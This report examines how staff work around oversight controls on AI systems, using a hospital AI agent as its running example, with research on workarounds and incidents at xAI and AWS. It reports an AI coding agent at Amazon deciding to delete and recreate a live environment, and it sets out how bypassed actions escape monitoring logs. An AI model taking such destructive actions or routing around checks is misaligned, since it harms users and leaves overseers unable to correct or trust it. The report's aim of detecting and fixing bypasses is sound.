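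These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The second group includes medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to the hospital's system. The amendment did not change the wording on competence, training, authority and support, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

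Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to approve every action. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues that lawmakers shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test with planted commands supports it, and the general duties in both articles allow the alternatives.

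The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is more doubtful. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The number of requests per shift is one such cause, and the hospital controls it. An inspector could reasonably ask whether a nurse with 90 requests to answer has "the necessary support". A planted-error test would be better evidence than a training certificate, although neither article sets a minimum catch rate.

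## Why staff work around controls and what it costs

A planted-error test measures how well nurses check the requests they receive, but some requests may never reach them. Suppose a few accounts at the hospital can order blood tests without a second approval, and a busy ward starts running the agent from one of them. The agent's orders then go through at once without appearing on the nurses' screen, and the result of the planted-error test stays the same. Researchers found similar workarounds in hospitals, call centres, hotels and paper mills long before anyone supervised AI agents, and most of what they know about the causes comes from those workplaces.

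### What counts as a workaround

A practice counts as a workaround only if staff deliberately depart from a formal control to get a task done, and nobody responsible for the control has agreed to it.

Suppose a nurse confirms a sepsis alert without examining the patient. If the nurse meant to press the button for a different alert, this is an error. If the nurse wanted to clear the screen and get back to another patient, it is a workaround. If the nurse hoped a false confirmation would discredit the system, it is sabotage. If the hospital's written procedure lets nurses confirm from the desk when they have seen the patient within the past hour, the nurse may have used a permitted exception. The log records the same click in all four cases, but a clearer screen would prevent only the error, and a disciplinary hearing makes sense only for the sabotage.

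Researchers can't always tell by watching whether an act is a workaround. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, sometimes had to classify an act by its cause. It counted an unchecked wristband as a workaround if, for example, the nurse had skipped the check because it took too long.

The information systems researcher Steven Alter (2014) defines a workaround more broadly in *Theory of Workarounds*, as any goal-driven change to a way of working that gets people past an obstacle, even if the obstacle is a broken machine and no rule is involved. He excludes accidents and mistakes, because they have no goal, and attacks by outsiders, who don't take part in the work. He doesn't exclude fraud by insiders, and he leaves open where a questionable workaround becomes plain deception. One of his examples is a technician who recorded their own mistake as "customer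 error", which he calls lying.

An organisation has to draw that line itself, and the person's motive is a reasonable guide. The telecoms company Verizon collects data on security breaches from almost a hundred organisations each year. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists convenience as a motive in 60% of the cases where insiders misused their access, money in 33% and a grudge in 4%. A common example of convenience was an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. These figures cover only detected cases, and insiders who steal data are hard to detect, so the true share of thieves may be higher.

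The boundary of permitted exceptions is also unclear, because managers often know about a workaround and let it continue. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds (2014)* examined such decisions in two organisations. A ward manager who overlooks nurses confirming from the desk, without examining the patient, does not make this a permitted exception, because the people responsible for the sepsis system still assume that a nurse has examined every patient and will set its thresholds on that assumption. An exception is permitted only if those people know about it, agree to it and can see when staff use it.

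### Barcodes on doorjambs and sleeves

The most detailed study of workarounds to a safety control looks at barcode scanning in hospitals. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. A computer compares both with the doctor's order and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse can override the alert, or give the drug without a scan, but must enter a reason. Like the sepsis confirmation, this control depends on the nurse doing a check at the bedside.

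For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They expected people to be reluctant to talk about shortcuts and drug errors, so they combined several methods. They carried out 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists and managers, and attended staff meetings. A team at one hospital mapped each step of giving a drug and listed 202 ways the process could fail, 92 of them involving the barcode system. The researchers also analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

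A study of hospital barcode systems for giving drugs found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband or having a second nurse check a high-risk drug. In another seven, they changed a step or added one. Some nurses copied patients' barcodes and stuck the copies to doorjambs, carts and supply cupboards, or wore several on a sleeve. The remaining type was doing steps in the wrong order, such as recording a drug as taken before the patient had swallowed it.

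The researchers also listed 31 probable causes. Eleven concerned the technology, twelve the organisation, and only eight the task, the patient or the surroundings. Wristbands got wet, torn or chewed. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had stuck a label over them reminding staff to scan. Some batteries failed, so staff kept all of them charging, which made them fail sooner. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so a nurse at the bedside couldn't see an alert on the cart in the corridor.

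In the month of records, nurses overrode the drug check for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%) and the patient check on 6,035 of 142,203 occasions (4.2%). These figures don't measure how often nurses used workarounds. Many overrides were permitted exceptions, because the designers had provided the override for problems such as a torn label. Some workarounds also produced no override. If a nurse scanned a copy of the barcode on a doorjamb, the computer still received the right barcode.

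The reasons nurses entered are also of limited help. For 24,620 of the drug overrides, or 77%, the entry amounted to "it wouldn't scan", which doesn't show whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. The researchers found a reason such as "no need to scan" in just four cases across both kinds of override, but nurses who thought the check pointless had little incentive to type that into a hospital computer. However, the observers saw the dead batteries and chewed wristbands for themselves, so the equipment was clearly a large part of the problem.

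Koppel and colleagues judged which errors each workaround could lead to, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient, but did not measure how often each workaround occurred or how many patients it harmed. The systems they studied are twenty years old, although a later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still found problems with missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible software and interruptions at work.

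### How people decide on a workaround

Alter developed his theory from about 300 articles on workarounds in many kinds of work. In it, managers and designers first set up a way of working, with goals, rules, monitoring and rewards. Someone then meets an obstacle, sees a need to get round it and thinks of possible workarounds. The person weighs the effort, the benefits, the risk of getting caught and perhaps the ethics, then picks one or gives up. The consequences may affect people who had no part in the decision.

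A nurse on a ward wants a blood test now, but the agent can't order it until a second nurse approves, and the second nurse is with another patient. The first nurse knows that a colleague's account needs no second approval, expects the colleague not to mind, and believes that nobody reads the log. Each of these beliefs makes the nurse more likely to use that account, and the hospital can influence most of them. It could allow doctors as well as nurses to approve the request, or remove the unnecessary rights from the colleague's account.

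Alter distinguishes two underlying problems, which can occur together. The first is an obstacle to work that everybody wants done. The nurse with a dead scanner and the hospital both want the patient to get the right drug, and a better scanner solves the nurse's problem. The second is a conflict of goals. In one study Alter cites, managers helped sales staff choose which quarter to report their sales in, so that everyone looked good to senior management. Better sales software would not have solved that problem for senior management.

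*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes (2014)*, a study of several cases, also concluded that employees compare the risks and benefits of a workaround before using it. But Alter's theory is closer to a checklist of influences than to a prediction, because it doesn't specify how much monitoring would outweigh a given amount of time pressure. Alter himself describes its sequence as basically rationalist, and a new nurse who confirms alerts from the desk because everyone else does may never have considered the risks and benefits.

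### The compliance budget

Weighing each workaround separately also leaves out the other controls the person has to follow. A nurse may read the agent's requests carefully at the start of a shift and approve them unread at the end, even though the rule, the screen and the risk to patients are the same.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the personal drawbacks and benefits they had experienced or expected. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point and then comply less. They compared this limited willingness to a budget, which an organisation should spend on the controls that matter most.

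A new control can weaken an old one. Suppose a nurse is willing to spend 30 minutes of a shift on controls. Logging in and out takes 10 minutes, double-checking drugs takes 12, and reading the agent's requests takes 8. The hospital then adds a daily form about the use of AI that takes 10 minutes, so the nurse has to save 10 minutes somewhere. The form has a deadline and a manager who chases it, and a colleague is waiting for the drug check, but the nurse can approve a request unread with one click. The nurse will probably save most of the time on the requests, even if they protect patients far better than the form does. The hospital will still receive every form and every approval, so it won't be able to tell from these records which requests went unread.

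The budget in minutes is only an illustration. Seventeen interviews can show what reasons people give, but can't establish anyone's limit or whether it changes from day to day. People may also blame the burden of security rules for something they did out of habit. The account is still useful because it draws attention to who bears the burden of a control. A careful approval takes the nurse's time, but most of the benefit goes to patients and the hospital.

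Threats of punishment may not work well. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) criticised organisations that still rely on banning behaviour and punishing those who don't comply. Threats make the consequences of being caught worse, but they don't make complying any quicker. Staff who don't have time to comply therefore have a reason to prefer workarounds that leave no trace.

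### When nothing goes wrong

Some workarounds outlive the problem that caused them. Alter cites a factory where engineers set up a temporary manual procedure for a new grinding machine. The operators came to depend on it and stopped the engineers from removing it, so the factory never made full use of the machine. In another study he cites, medical interns passed a list of workarounds on to the next group.

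The best-known account of how people get used to a danger is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was supposed to prevent. The shuttles came back safely, and after engineers analysed the damage, they and their managers accepted it as a tolerable risk. Further damage on later flights alarmed them less because they compared it with what they had already accepted. On the very cold morning of Challenger's final launch, a seal failed completely. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such damage the normalisation of deviance.

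Nurses can have the same experience with a skipped check. Suppose that confirming an alert from the desk seriously harms a patient once in 1,000 times. A nurse who has done it 200 times has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of having seen no harm. Those 200 harmless shortcuts are statistically compatible with a harm rate as high as about 1.5%, but to the nurse they seem like good evidence that the practice is safe. If the hospital's nurses take the shortcut 20,000 times a year, it will seriously harm about 20 patients, but hardly any nurse will see more than one of them.

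Many people now use Vaughan's term for any routine rule-breaking that has no consequences. In the case she studied, however, the engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor mostly followed the rules, including the formal procedure for accepting a risk, while their standard for what was acceptable gradually changed. The Challenger disaster is therefore not direct evidence about staff who skip checks, although the same mechanism could well apply to them. It also suggests that a hospital's standards can drift without any workaround, for example if a committee raises the sepsis system's alert threshold a little every year and nothing seems to go wrong.

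The three accounts imply different outcomes after a repair. If nurses copied barcodes only because the scanners kept failing, better scanners should end the practice, as Alter's theory would suggest. On the budget account, better scanners would also give nurses more patience for other controls. But if the copies have become normal, nurses will keep using them even when the scanners work. A hospital that replaces its scanners should therefore check whether the workaround has stopped.

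### Unapproved tools and accounts

The simplest way for staff to work around the controls on an AI system is to use a different system. AI tools or accounts that staff use for work without their employer's permission are usually called shadow AI. For example, a nurse who finds the hospital's approved assistant slow might paste a patient's notes into a personal chatbot account and ask for a handover summary. The summary may be excellent, but the hospital has no log of it, no contract covering the data, and no chance to test the model.

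According to a widely quoted figure from Verizon's 2026 report, 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through accounts that didn't belong to the company. The figure leaves out personal devices, such as a nurse's private phone. It also doesn't show what anyone typed, or whether the employer had forbidden private accounts. It therefore measures how many users are outside their employer's account controls, a wider group than those who have leaked confidential data or knowingly broken a rule.

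The share of AI users on private accounts fell from 72% to 67% in a year, but the proportion of employees who regularly used AI on company devices (at least once every 15 days) rose from 15% to 45%. If the account figures also hold for regular users, which Verizon doesn't state, the proportion of all employees who regularly used AI through a private account rose from about 11% (0.72 × 0.15) to about 30% (0.67 × 0.45).

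According to the DBIR's own summary, the 45% covers regular users of AI, whether or not their employer has authorised the use. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), instead presents it as the share of employees who use unapproved AI. The data end in November 2025, so they don't reflect AI use in 2026.

Software that monitors data leaving a company shows the risk more directly. In Verizon's data from such software, shadow AI was the third most common risky act by insiders without malicious intent, and its share had risen fourfold in a year. Source code was by far the most common type of data they sent to outside AI models, while research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of the policy violations. In the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions. Many of these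 extensions collect information about the pages a user visits, which can include internal company pages, so data may leave without anyone deciding to send it.

### Skipped reviews

Staff can also use the approved system but skip the review, or have a second person sign without looking. Koppel and colleagues found both when hospitals required two nurses to check a high-risk drug. A signature given out of habit leaves the same record as a real review, and so does routine approval of an agent's actions.

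A skipped review caused a public failure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in May 2025. For part of one week, its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, included claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the chatbot, which users normally don't see. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

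xAI had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted the company. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to add checks so that employees can't change them without review. The promise implies that at least one person had been able to do so until then. The rule required a review, but the software evidently didn't enforce it.

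xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out, and its statement gave no motive. Without these facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a workaround by someone in a hurry, a deliberate abuse of access, or something a superior had asked for. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If both explanations are accurate, xAI had three months' warning that people could change the prompt without permission, and its review still didn't stop the second change.

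### Borrowed and excessive permissions

An access limit protects a system only if each account has the rights its user needs and no others. People defeat it when they share accounts, or when an administrator grants broad rights once to avoid handling many small requests. Both habits are older than AI, but agents make them more dangerous because an agent can usually do whatever the account it runs under can do. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may use excessive rights within seconds, even if a nurse with the same rights would never have noticed them.

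Reports about Amazon in 2026 show how hard it can be to classify such a case. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had at least two outages in December 2025 involving the company's own AI tools. According to The Standard's summary of the report, *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* noted that the agents reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator and that no second person had to review their changes.

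Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed the interruption on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. The Decoder had reported an earlier response in which Amazon said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something happened elsewhere in the company, but Amazon didn't make clear in its reply whether it did.

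In Amazon's version of events, nobody worked around a control. The misconfigured role was an error, and there was no mandatory review for staff to bypass. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems only after the outage. That response also weakens the contrast between user error and AI, because the outage, as reported, required both an account with too many rights and an agent that chose a drastic action. A person with the same rights might have made the same choice, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system.

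Amazon's leadership had also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use its AI tools every week, and was tracking their progress, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. These reports don't connect the goal to the outage. In Alter's theory, however, such a target is part of the reward system, and it could make staff elsewhere less willing to wait for a review or for narrower permissions. A hospital that ranked its wards by how much they used the agent would take the same risk.

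### Adjusted inputs and late records

Some staff follow every step of a control but change what they enter to get the result they want. Alter describes call centres where the insurance software would not show a price without complete customer details. Operators entered dummy data so they could answer the caller, but this filled the company's database with invented customer details.

In five nursing homes that Alter also mentions, the ordering software blocked excessive doses. The block was meant to make staff check with the pharmacist or doctor, but they most often entered the drug as several smaller doses instead. They were carrying out a doctor's order and may have thought the software was wrong.

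Staff can work around an AI system by changing what they tell it, because its output depends on that information. A doctor who wants an intensive care bed for a patient may describe the symptoms as slightly worse than they are to the agent that assigns beds. An employee whose request an automatic checker has refused may reword it until the checker accepts it, without changing the requested action. These workarounds can affect later decisions as well as the current one. If the hospital uses its records to test or retrain the system, the exaggerated symptoms become part of the evidence about which patients need intensive care.

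Records that staff complete afterwards cause a similar problem. A nurse who can't stop to enter a reason for each approval may fill in all the reasons at the end of the shift. A project team may write the required risk assessment once its AI system is already in use. The entries may be honest, but a reason written hours later can't have made anyone pause before the decision, and by then the writer knows how things turned out. Some records are never completed. Alter quotes a warning that clinicians who note patient information on paper, planning to enter it later, may lose the paper or forget about it.

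Deadlines can also lead staff to change what a record means. A child welfare service that Alter describes had seven days to complete each assessment, which was often too short for complex cases. It invented a category, "Review Initial Assessment", which hid that work on these cases was continuing. Anyone who relied on the service's figures would have thought that seven days were enough.

### What a bypass costs

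The harm a workaround does depends mostly on which actions avoid the control. Suppose the hospital's agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and an automatic check catches 95% of the harmful actions that pass through it. If every action passes through the check, it catches 95 harmful actions and misses five.

Suppose that 10% of all actions bypass the check. If staff bypass it at random, an average of 10 of the 100 harmful actions go unchecked, and the check catches 95% of the other 90, or 85.5 on average. But if the bypassed actions include half of the harmful ones, the check screens only 50 and catches an average of 47.5.

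| | Harmful actions checked | Caught | Missed or never checked | True catch rate | Catch rate in the control's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% of actions bypass at random | 90 | 85.5 | 14.5 | 85.5% | 95% |
| 10% bypass, including half of the harmful ones | 50 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 47.5% | 95% |

In general,

true catch rate = c × (1 − h)

where c is the share of harmful actions the control catches among those it checks, and h is the share of all harmful actions that bypass it. The total number of bypassed actions doesn't appear in the formula. If staff bypassed the check for 10% of actions but only one of the 100 harmful ones was among them, it would still catch 94%.

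It is hard to know in advance whether staff will skip the checks that matter least or the ones that matter most. Nurses who confirm from the desk only for patients they have just examined may be skipping the checks that are safest to skip. But people also bypass controls in emergencies, in unusual cases and when they expect a refusal, all situations where harmful actions are more likely. In the barcode study, nurses skipped scans in emergencies and for drugs that the computer didn't yet list. In the nursing homes, staff worked around the block on excessive doses when a dose was excessive, which is when the block was needed.

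The last column of the table shows why a hospital may not notice. Bypassed actions aren't in the log, so an auditor who examined every logged action would find that the check had caught 95% of the harmful ones in all three cases. Planted errors give the same result if the testers send them through the check. Without a bypass, the check stops 9.5 harmful actions per 1,000 it examines. When half of the harmful ones avoid it, the figure falls to 5.3, and a manager could easily conclude that the agent has become safer.

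A second control helps less than expected if the same workaround avoids both. Two independent checks that each catch 95% of harmful actions would together catch 99.75%. If a random 10% of actions bypass both, for example because someone runs the agent from an account that neither check covers, the pair catches only 89.8% of harmful actions. If half of the harmful actions bypass both, the pair catches 49.9%.

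A better check still catches only the harmful actions that pass through it. If half of them bypass it, improving the check from 95% to 99% would raise the share of all harmful actions caught from 47.5% to 49.5%. Instead, halving the share that bypass the original check would raise that figure to 71%. A hospital that looks only at its log would probably pay for the better check, because the log doesn't show the actions that bypass it.

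## Finding workarounds and deciding what to do about them

A specialist starts by establishing the purpose of each check, then compares the check's records with records from another source to find actions that bypassed it. Learning why staff bypass the check, and whether this leaves patients worse off, usually requires observing the wards and interviewing staff. The specialist then classifies the findings.

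### What each control is for

For each control, the specialist writes down which harm it should prevent, how it works and who relies on it. The entry for the bedside confirmation might read: "This prevents needless antibiotics because a nurse can see signs that the system can't detect. The doctor on call assumes that someone has examined the patient." The specialist should ask the people who designed the control, the nurses who follow it and the doctors who depend on it, because their answers may differ.

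The hospital can use the entry to judge workarounds by whether they serve the rule's purpose. A nurse who examines the patient and confirms the alert from the desk ten minutes later has still served that purpose, despite breaking the rule. The purpose is defeated if a nurse follows the rule by walking to the bed but only glances at the sleeping patient before confirming.

Sometimes nobody can name a harm that the control prevents. If no law requires it either, the hospital can drop it, which leaves staff more time and patience for the other controls.

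### Comparing actions with approvals

Suppose the hospital's AI agent changed 1,200 drug orders in one month, and each change needed a second nurse's approval. The specialist takes the list of changes from the pharmacy's system and looks for an approval for each one that was given before the change took effect and that matches the patient, drug and dose. The specialist finds matching approvals for 1,080 changes and none for the other 120.

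Comparing totals would not be enough, because both systems would show 1,200 if nurses had also approved 120 requests that the agent never carried out.

The 120 unmatched changes are not necessarily workarounds. Explaining each one takes about half an hour of reading charts and asking questions, so the specialist draws 40 at random and multiplies the results by three:

| What happened | Changes in the sample | Estimate for all 120 |
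|---|---|---|
| A nurse approved the change, but the patient had moved beds and the records didn't match | 14 | 42 |
| A nurse used the permitted emergency exception and noted it on paper | 8 | 24 |
| A nurse ran the agent from a colleague's account that needs no second approval | 12 | 36 |
| A second nurse agreed aloud, and nobody entered it until later | 4 | 12 |
| No explanation found | 2 | 6 |

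A manager who announced 120 violations would have accused many nurses who had followed the rules. The estimates are also rough, and the true number of changes made from a borrowed account could be from about 22 to 50, or 2 to 4% of all changes.

A random sample can easily miss a rare danger, so the specialist should also examine every unmatched change to a drug such as insulin, where a wrong dose can kill.

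The 1,080 matched changes are also worth checking, because an approval given two seconds after the request, or by a nurse who wasn't on duty, may not have involved any review. The comparison also can't detect work that neither system records, such as a nurse pasting a patient's notes into a private chatbot.

### Watching ordinary and busy days

Suppose nine of the twelve borrowed-account changes came from one ward at night. The observer should visit that ward at night and also on a quiet afternoon. If nurses borrow the account only when the ward is short-staffed, the cause is probably the wait for a second nurse. If they also borrow it when three colleagues are free, they may think the approval is pointless, or they may have got used to the other account.

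The number of visits also affects what an observer sees. If a practice occurs on one shift in ten, an observer who attends ten randomly chosen shifts has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a 90% chance, the observer needs 22 shifts. If the practice occurs only on understaffed nights, an observer who attends only afternoon shifts will never see it.

Each time a nurse departs from the procedure, the observer notes what the nurse was trying to do, what stood in the way, what the nurse did instead and who helped. The observer and the ward should agree beforehand that the observer will speak up if a patient is in immediate danger.

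Observation also improves the interviews that follow. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of algorithms at an agency in Wisconsin, researchers observed meetings, then based 20 interviews on what they had seen. A nurse asked "Do you follow the approval procedure?" knows that the safe answer is yes. Answering truthfully is easier when the interviewer was there and asks, "Last night you switched to the other computer. What would have happened if you had waited?"

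### Interviewing staff and classifying the practices

Good questions are about the work rather than the nurse's obedience. The interviewer can ask what, beyond the written procedure, a new colleague would have to learn to get through a night shift, or what would go wrong if everyone followed the procedure exactly for a week. The interviewer also needs to talk to the second nurses, who may say that requests arrive while they are washing a patient, or that they approve whatever a trusted colleague sends. Nobody will say such things without protection from punishment, so the hospital has to arrange it before the first interview.

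The specialist then classifies each practice without naming the people who use it. They first set aside errors, permitted exceptions and deliberate abuse. For each remaining practice, they record whether the purpose of the control is still served, which obstacle causes the practice, how often it occurs, what the worst plausible result is, and whether anyone would notice a mistake in time to correct it.

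The hospital may want to let staff confirm from the desk ten minutes after an examination, but not six hours after.

### Repairing, adopting or blocking

Repairing a control means changing it so that staff can follow it and still get their work done. This is usually the best response when staff agree with the control's purpose but can't follow it in practice. If nurses borrow the account because the second nurse is busy, the hospital could let the doctor on call or a nurse on the next ward approve requests by phone. A repair that needs new software can take months, and the hospital has to decide what staff should do in the meantime.

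The hospital can also write the practice into the procedure. Agreeing aloud already works on a busy ward, and other nurses need no persuading to do it. Once the practice is official, the hospital can teach it, record how often nurses use it and test it with planted errors. The new rule has to include whatever makes the practice safe. For example, the second nurse might repeat the patient's name, the drug and the dose, and enter the approval within 15 minutes. Staff also tend to stretch shortcuts once the hospital allows them. If nurses may confirm from the desk within ten minutes of an examination, some will soon confirm up to an hour later unless the software checks the time.

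Blocking makes the workaround technically impossible, for example by removing the borrowed account's right to run the agent without approval. A block works at night and on staff who never read the memo. But it doesn't remove the obstacle that led to the workaround, and nurses who can't get a drug for a patient will look for another way. A block on urgent work therefore needs an emergency route, which hospitals often call "breaking the glass". The nurse gives a reason and can proceed at once, the software alerts a senior colleague, and someone reviews the case the next day.

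Many practices need two of these responses together. If the hospital blocks the borrowed account but approvals stay slow, staff will probably find another workaround. Suppose the hospital repeats the comparison a month later and finds that borrowed-account changes have fallen from 36 to none, while emergency changes have risen from 24 to 55. Unless there were unusually many emergencies, staff are now using the emergency route to avoid the slow approvals.

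| Practice | Is the purpose still served? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A second nurse agrees aloud and enters it later | Yes, if the nurse hears the patient's name and the dose | Adopt, with a read-back and a time limit |
| A nurse confirms from the desk soon after an examination | Yes | Adopt, with a limit that the software checks |
| A nurse confirms from the desk without a recent examination | No | Repair, by sending fewer alerts or adding staff |
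| A nurse runs the agent from a borrowed account | No | Block, and make approvals faster |
| An engineer changes the alert threshold without review | No | Block at once |

Managers can also leave a practice alone. This is reasonable if the worst result is trivial and the people who rely on the control know about the practice.

### When informal judgment is not enough

Staff can often judge a shortcut well because they see what happens after they take it, but they can't reliably judge the risk of rare, serious harm this way. By the statistical rule of three, if a practice has caused no harm in n uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that a practice seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 uses without such harm, and someone would have to check the outcome of every one.

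The hospital should therefore not leave a practice to informal judgment if a mistake could kill or permanently injure someone before anyone could correct it. The same applies if one person's shortcut affects many patients, as when an engineer changes the alert threshold for every ward, or if the practice removes the record that would reveal a mistake. The hospital should block such practices first and study their causes afterwards, even if nearly everyone follows them, because a dangerous practice will harm more people when it is common.

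Blocking an action can be more dangerous than allowing it. A patient who needs a drug within minutes may die while the nurse waits for an approver. Here too, the hospital should write down the conditions under which a nurse may act alone, rather than rely on each nurse's own idea of what counts as an emergency. It should also review every case in which a nurse acts alone.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

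Some informal practices make a system work. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how Duke University's hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate patients' risk of sepsis. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Duke began the project in 2016 to improve on simpler pop-up alerts, which overloaded staff had learned to dismiss. With Sepsis Watch, nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the system and phoned emergency department doctors about high-risk patients.

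The calls put the nurses in an awkward position. They had not seen the patients, and *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of the study (Royer, 2020), points out that telling a doctor whom to worry about reversed the usual hierarchy. If a doctor doubted an alert, the nurse couldn't explain why the model had raised it.

The nurses found their own ways to make the alerts usable. They timed calls to suit the doctors' schedules and sometimes discussed several patients in one call to interrupt them less, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", which means mending the routines and relationships that a new technology disrupts. They found that rapid response nurses did most of it, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

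Most of it was not strictly a workaround, because phoning the doctors was part of the nurses' official role. But a specialist would find it with the same methods, and a hospital that didn't know about it could easily destroy it. For example, a rule that nurses must call within one minute of every alert, meant as a stricter control, might teach doctors to ignore the phone as they had ignored the pop-ups.

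The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that Duke's performance on a three-hour measure of sepsis treatment doubled after the launch in November 2018. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's contribution from the nurses', so a hospital that bought only the model would have no good reason to expect the same result.

### Child-welfare screeners and robot minders

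Staff can also protect people by disagreeing with a system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls about possible child abuse have used an algorithm since 2016 to help decide which cases need priority. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed these workers for a 2022 study. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), a later paper that summarises the study, the workers had little or no chance to learn about the tool or how to use it well. They were unsure how to combine its predictions of long-term risk with their own assessment of a child's immediate safety.

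The workers had information that the tool lacked, such as what a caller had just told them. A technical fault let researchers test whether the workers' judgment helped, because it had made the tool display some wrong scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

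This is good evidence for letting staff disagree with the tool, but weaker evidence for tolerating workarounds, because the agency had given its workers a formal way to override it. Kawakami and colleagues' findings also suggest that if workers have to guess what a score means, they may guess differently, and whether the agency investigates a family could then depend on which worker answered the phone.

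Robots need similar help. In *Minding the Stop-Gap* (2025), Lee, Fox and colleagues draw on observations at several workplaces with robots to describe "stop-gap labor", the unplanned tasks that workers take on when robots make unexpected errors. The researchers argue that these tasks can persist, though people often regard them as temporary, and that they can burden workers and may even make them less efficient than before. Kang and Fox (2022) spent nearly two years studying airport janitors who had to support floor-cleaning robots during the pandemic.

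*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes delivery robot operators in Seoul who wore casual clothes and face masks, carried controllers, hid in nearby buildings and came out only when customers struggled to collect their orders. Restaurant staff, who used to hand orders to a courier at the counter, had to carry them outside and load them into the robots. The researchers call this arrangement "staged autonomy".

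### What helpful practices can hide

The people who keep a poor system running also make it look better than it is. Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck 20 times a day and an attendant frees it within a minute each time. The company's figures show the robot completing its deliveries. A manager who sees only those figures may decide the attendant is unnecessary, and with no one to free it, the robot may then block a wheelchair ramp for an hour.

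Helpful practices can also harm the people they are meant to help. If sepsis alerts arrive every 20 minutes and a nurse waits until there are three to discuss, the first patient waits 40 minutes for the call. There is no evidence that Duke's nurses caused such delays, but Duke's records might not have made them obvious. According to Duke Health, the timer for monitoring treatment starts once a doctor decides to treat the patient, so it would not include any delay before the call.

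HealthExec describes the Duke nurses' efforts as difficult, emotional and harmful to their own well-being. A hospital that depends on unrecorded goodwill can lose its protection when two experienced nurses resign, even if the software and rules stay the same.

In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein examines a case where such efforts didn't lead to a better system. Apotti, a records platform for health and social care in southern Finland, went live in November 2018 after hundreds of professionals had helped to adapt it. In October 2020, the managing director of the company behind it said that the benefits might take years to appear. In a 2021 survey, fewer than 10% of physicians agreed that information systems improved the quality of care, compared with 44% before Apotti. Ruckenstein's team held four workshops with doctors in March 2023 and found that they were still correcting entries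 and adjusting their routines. She argues that these repairs can both deepen and hide an organisation's tensions. The case shows that managers can treat a lasting burden as a temporary problem for years, although Apotti is a records platform rather than an AI system, and doctors who attend a workshop about its problems may be unusually dissatisfied.

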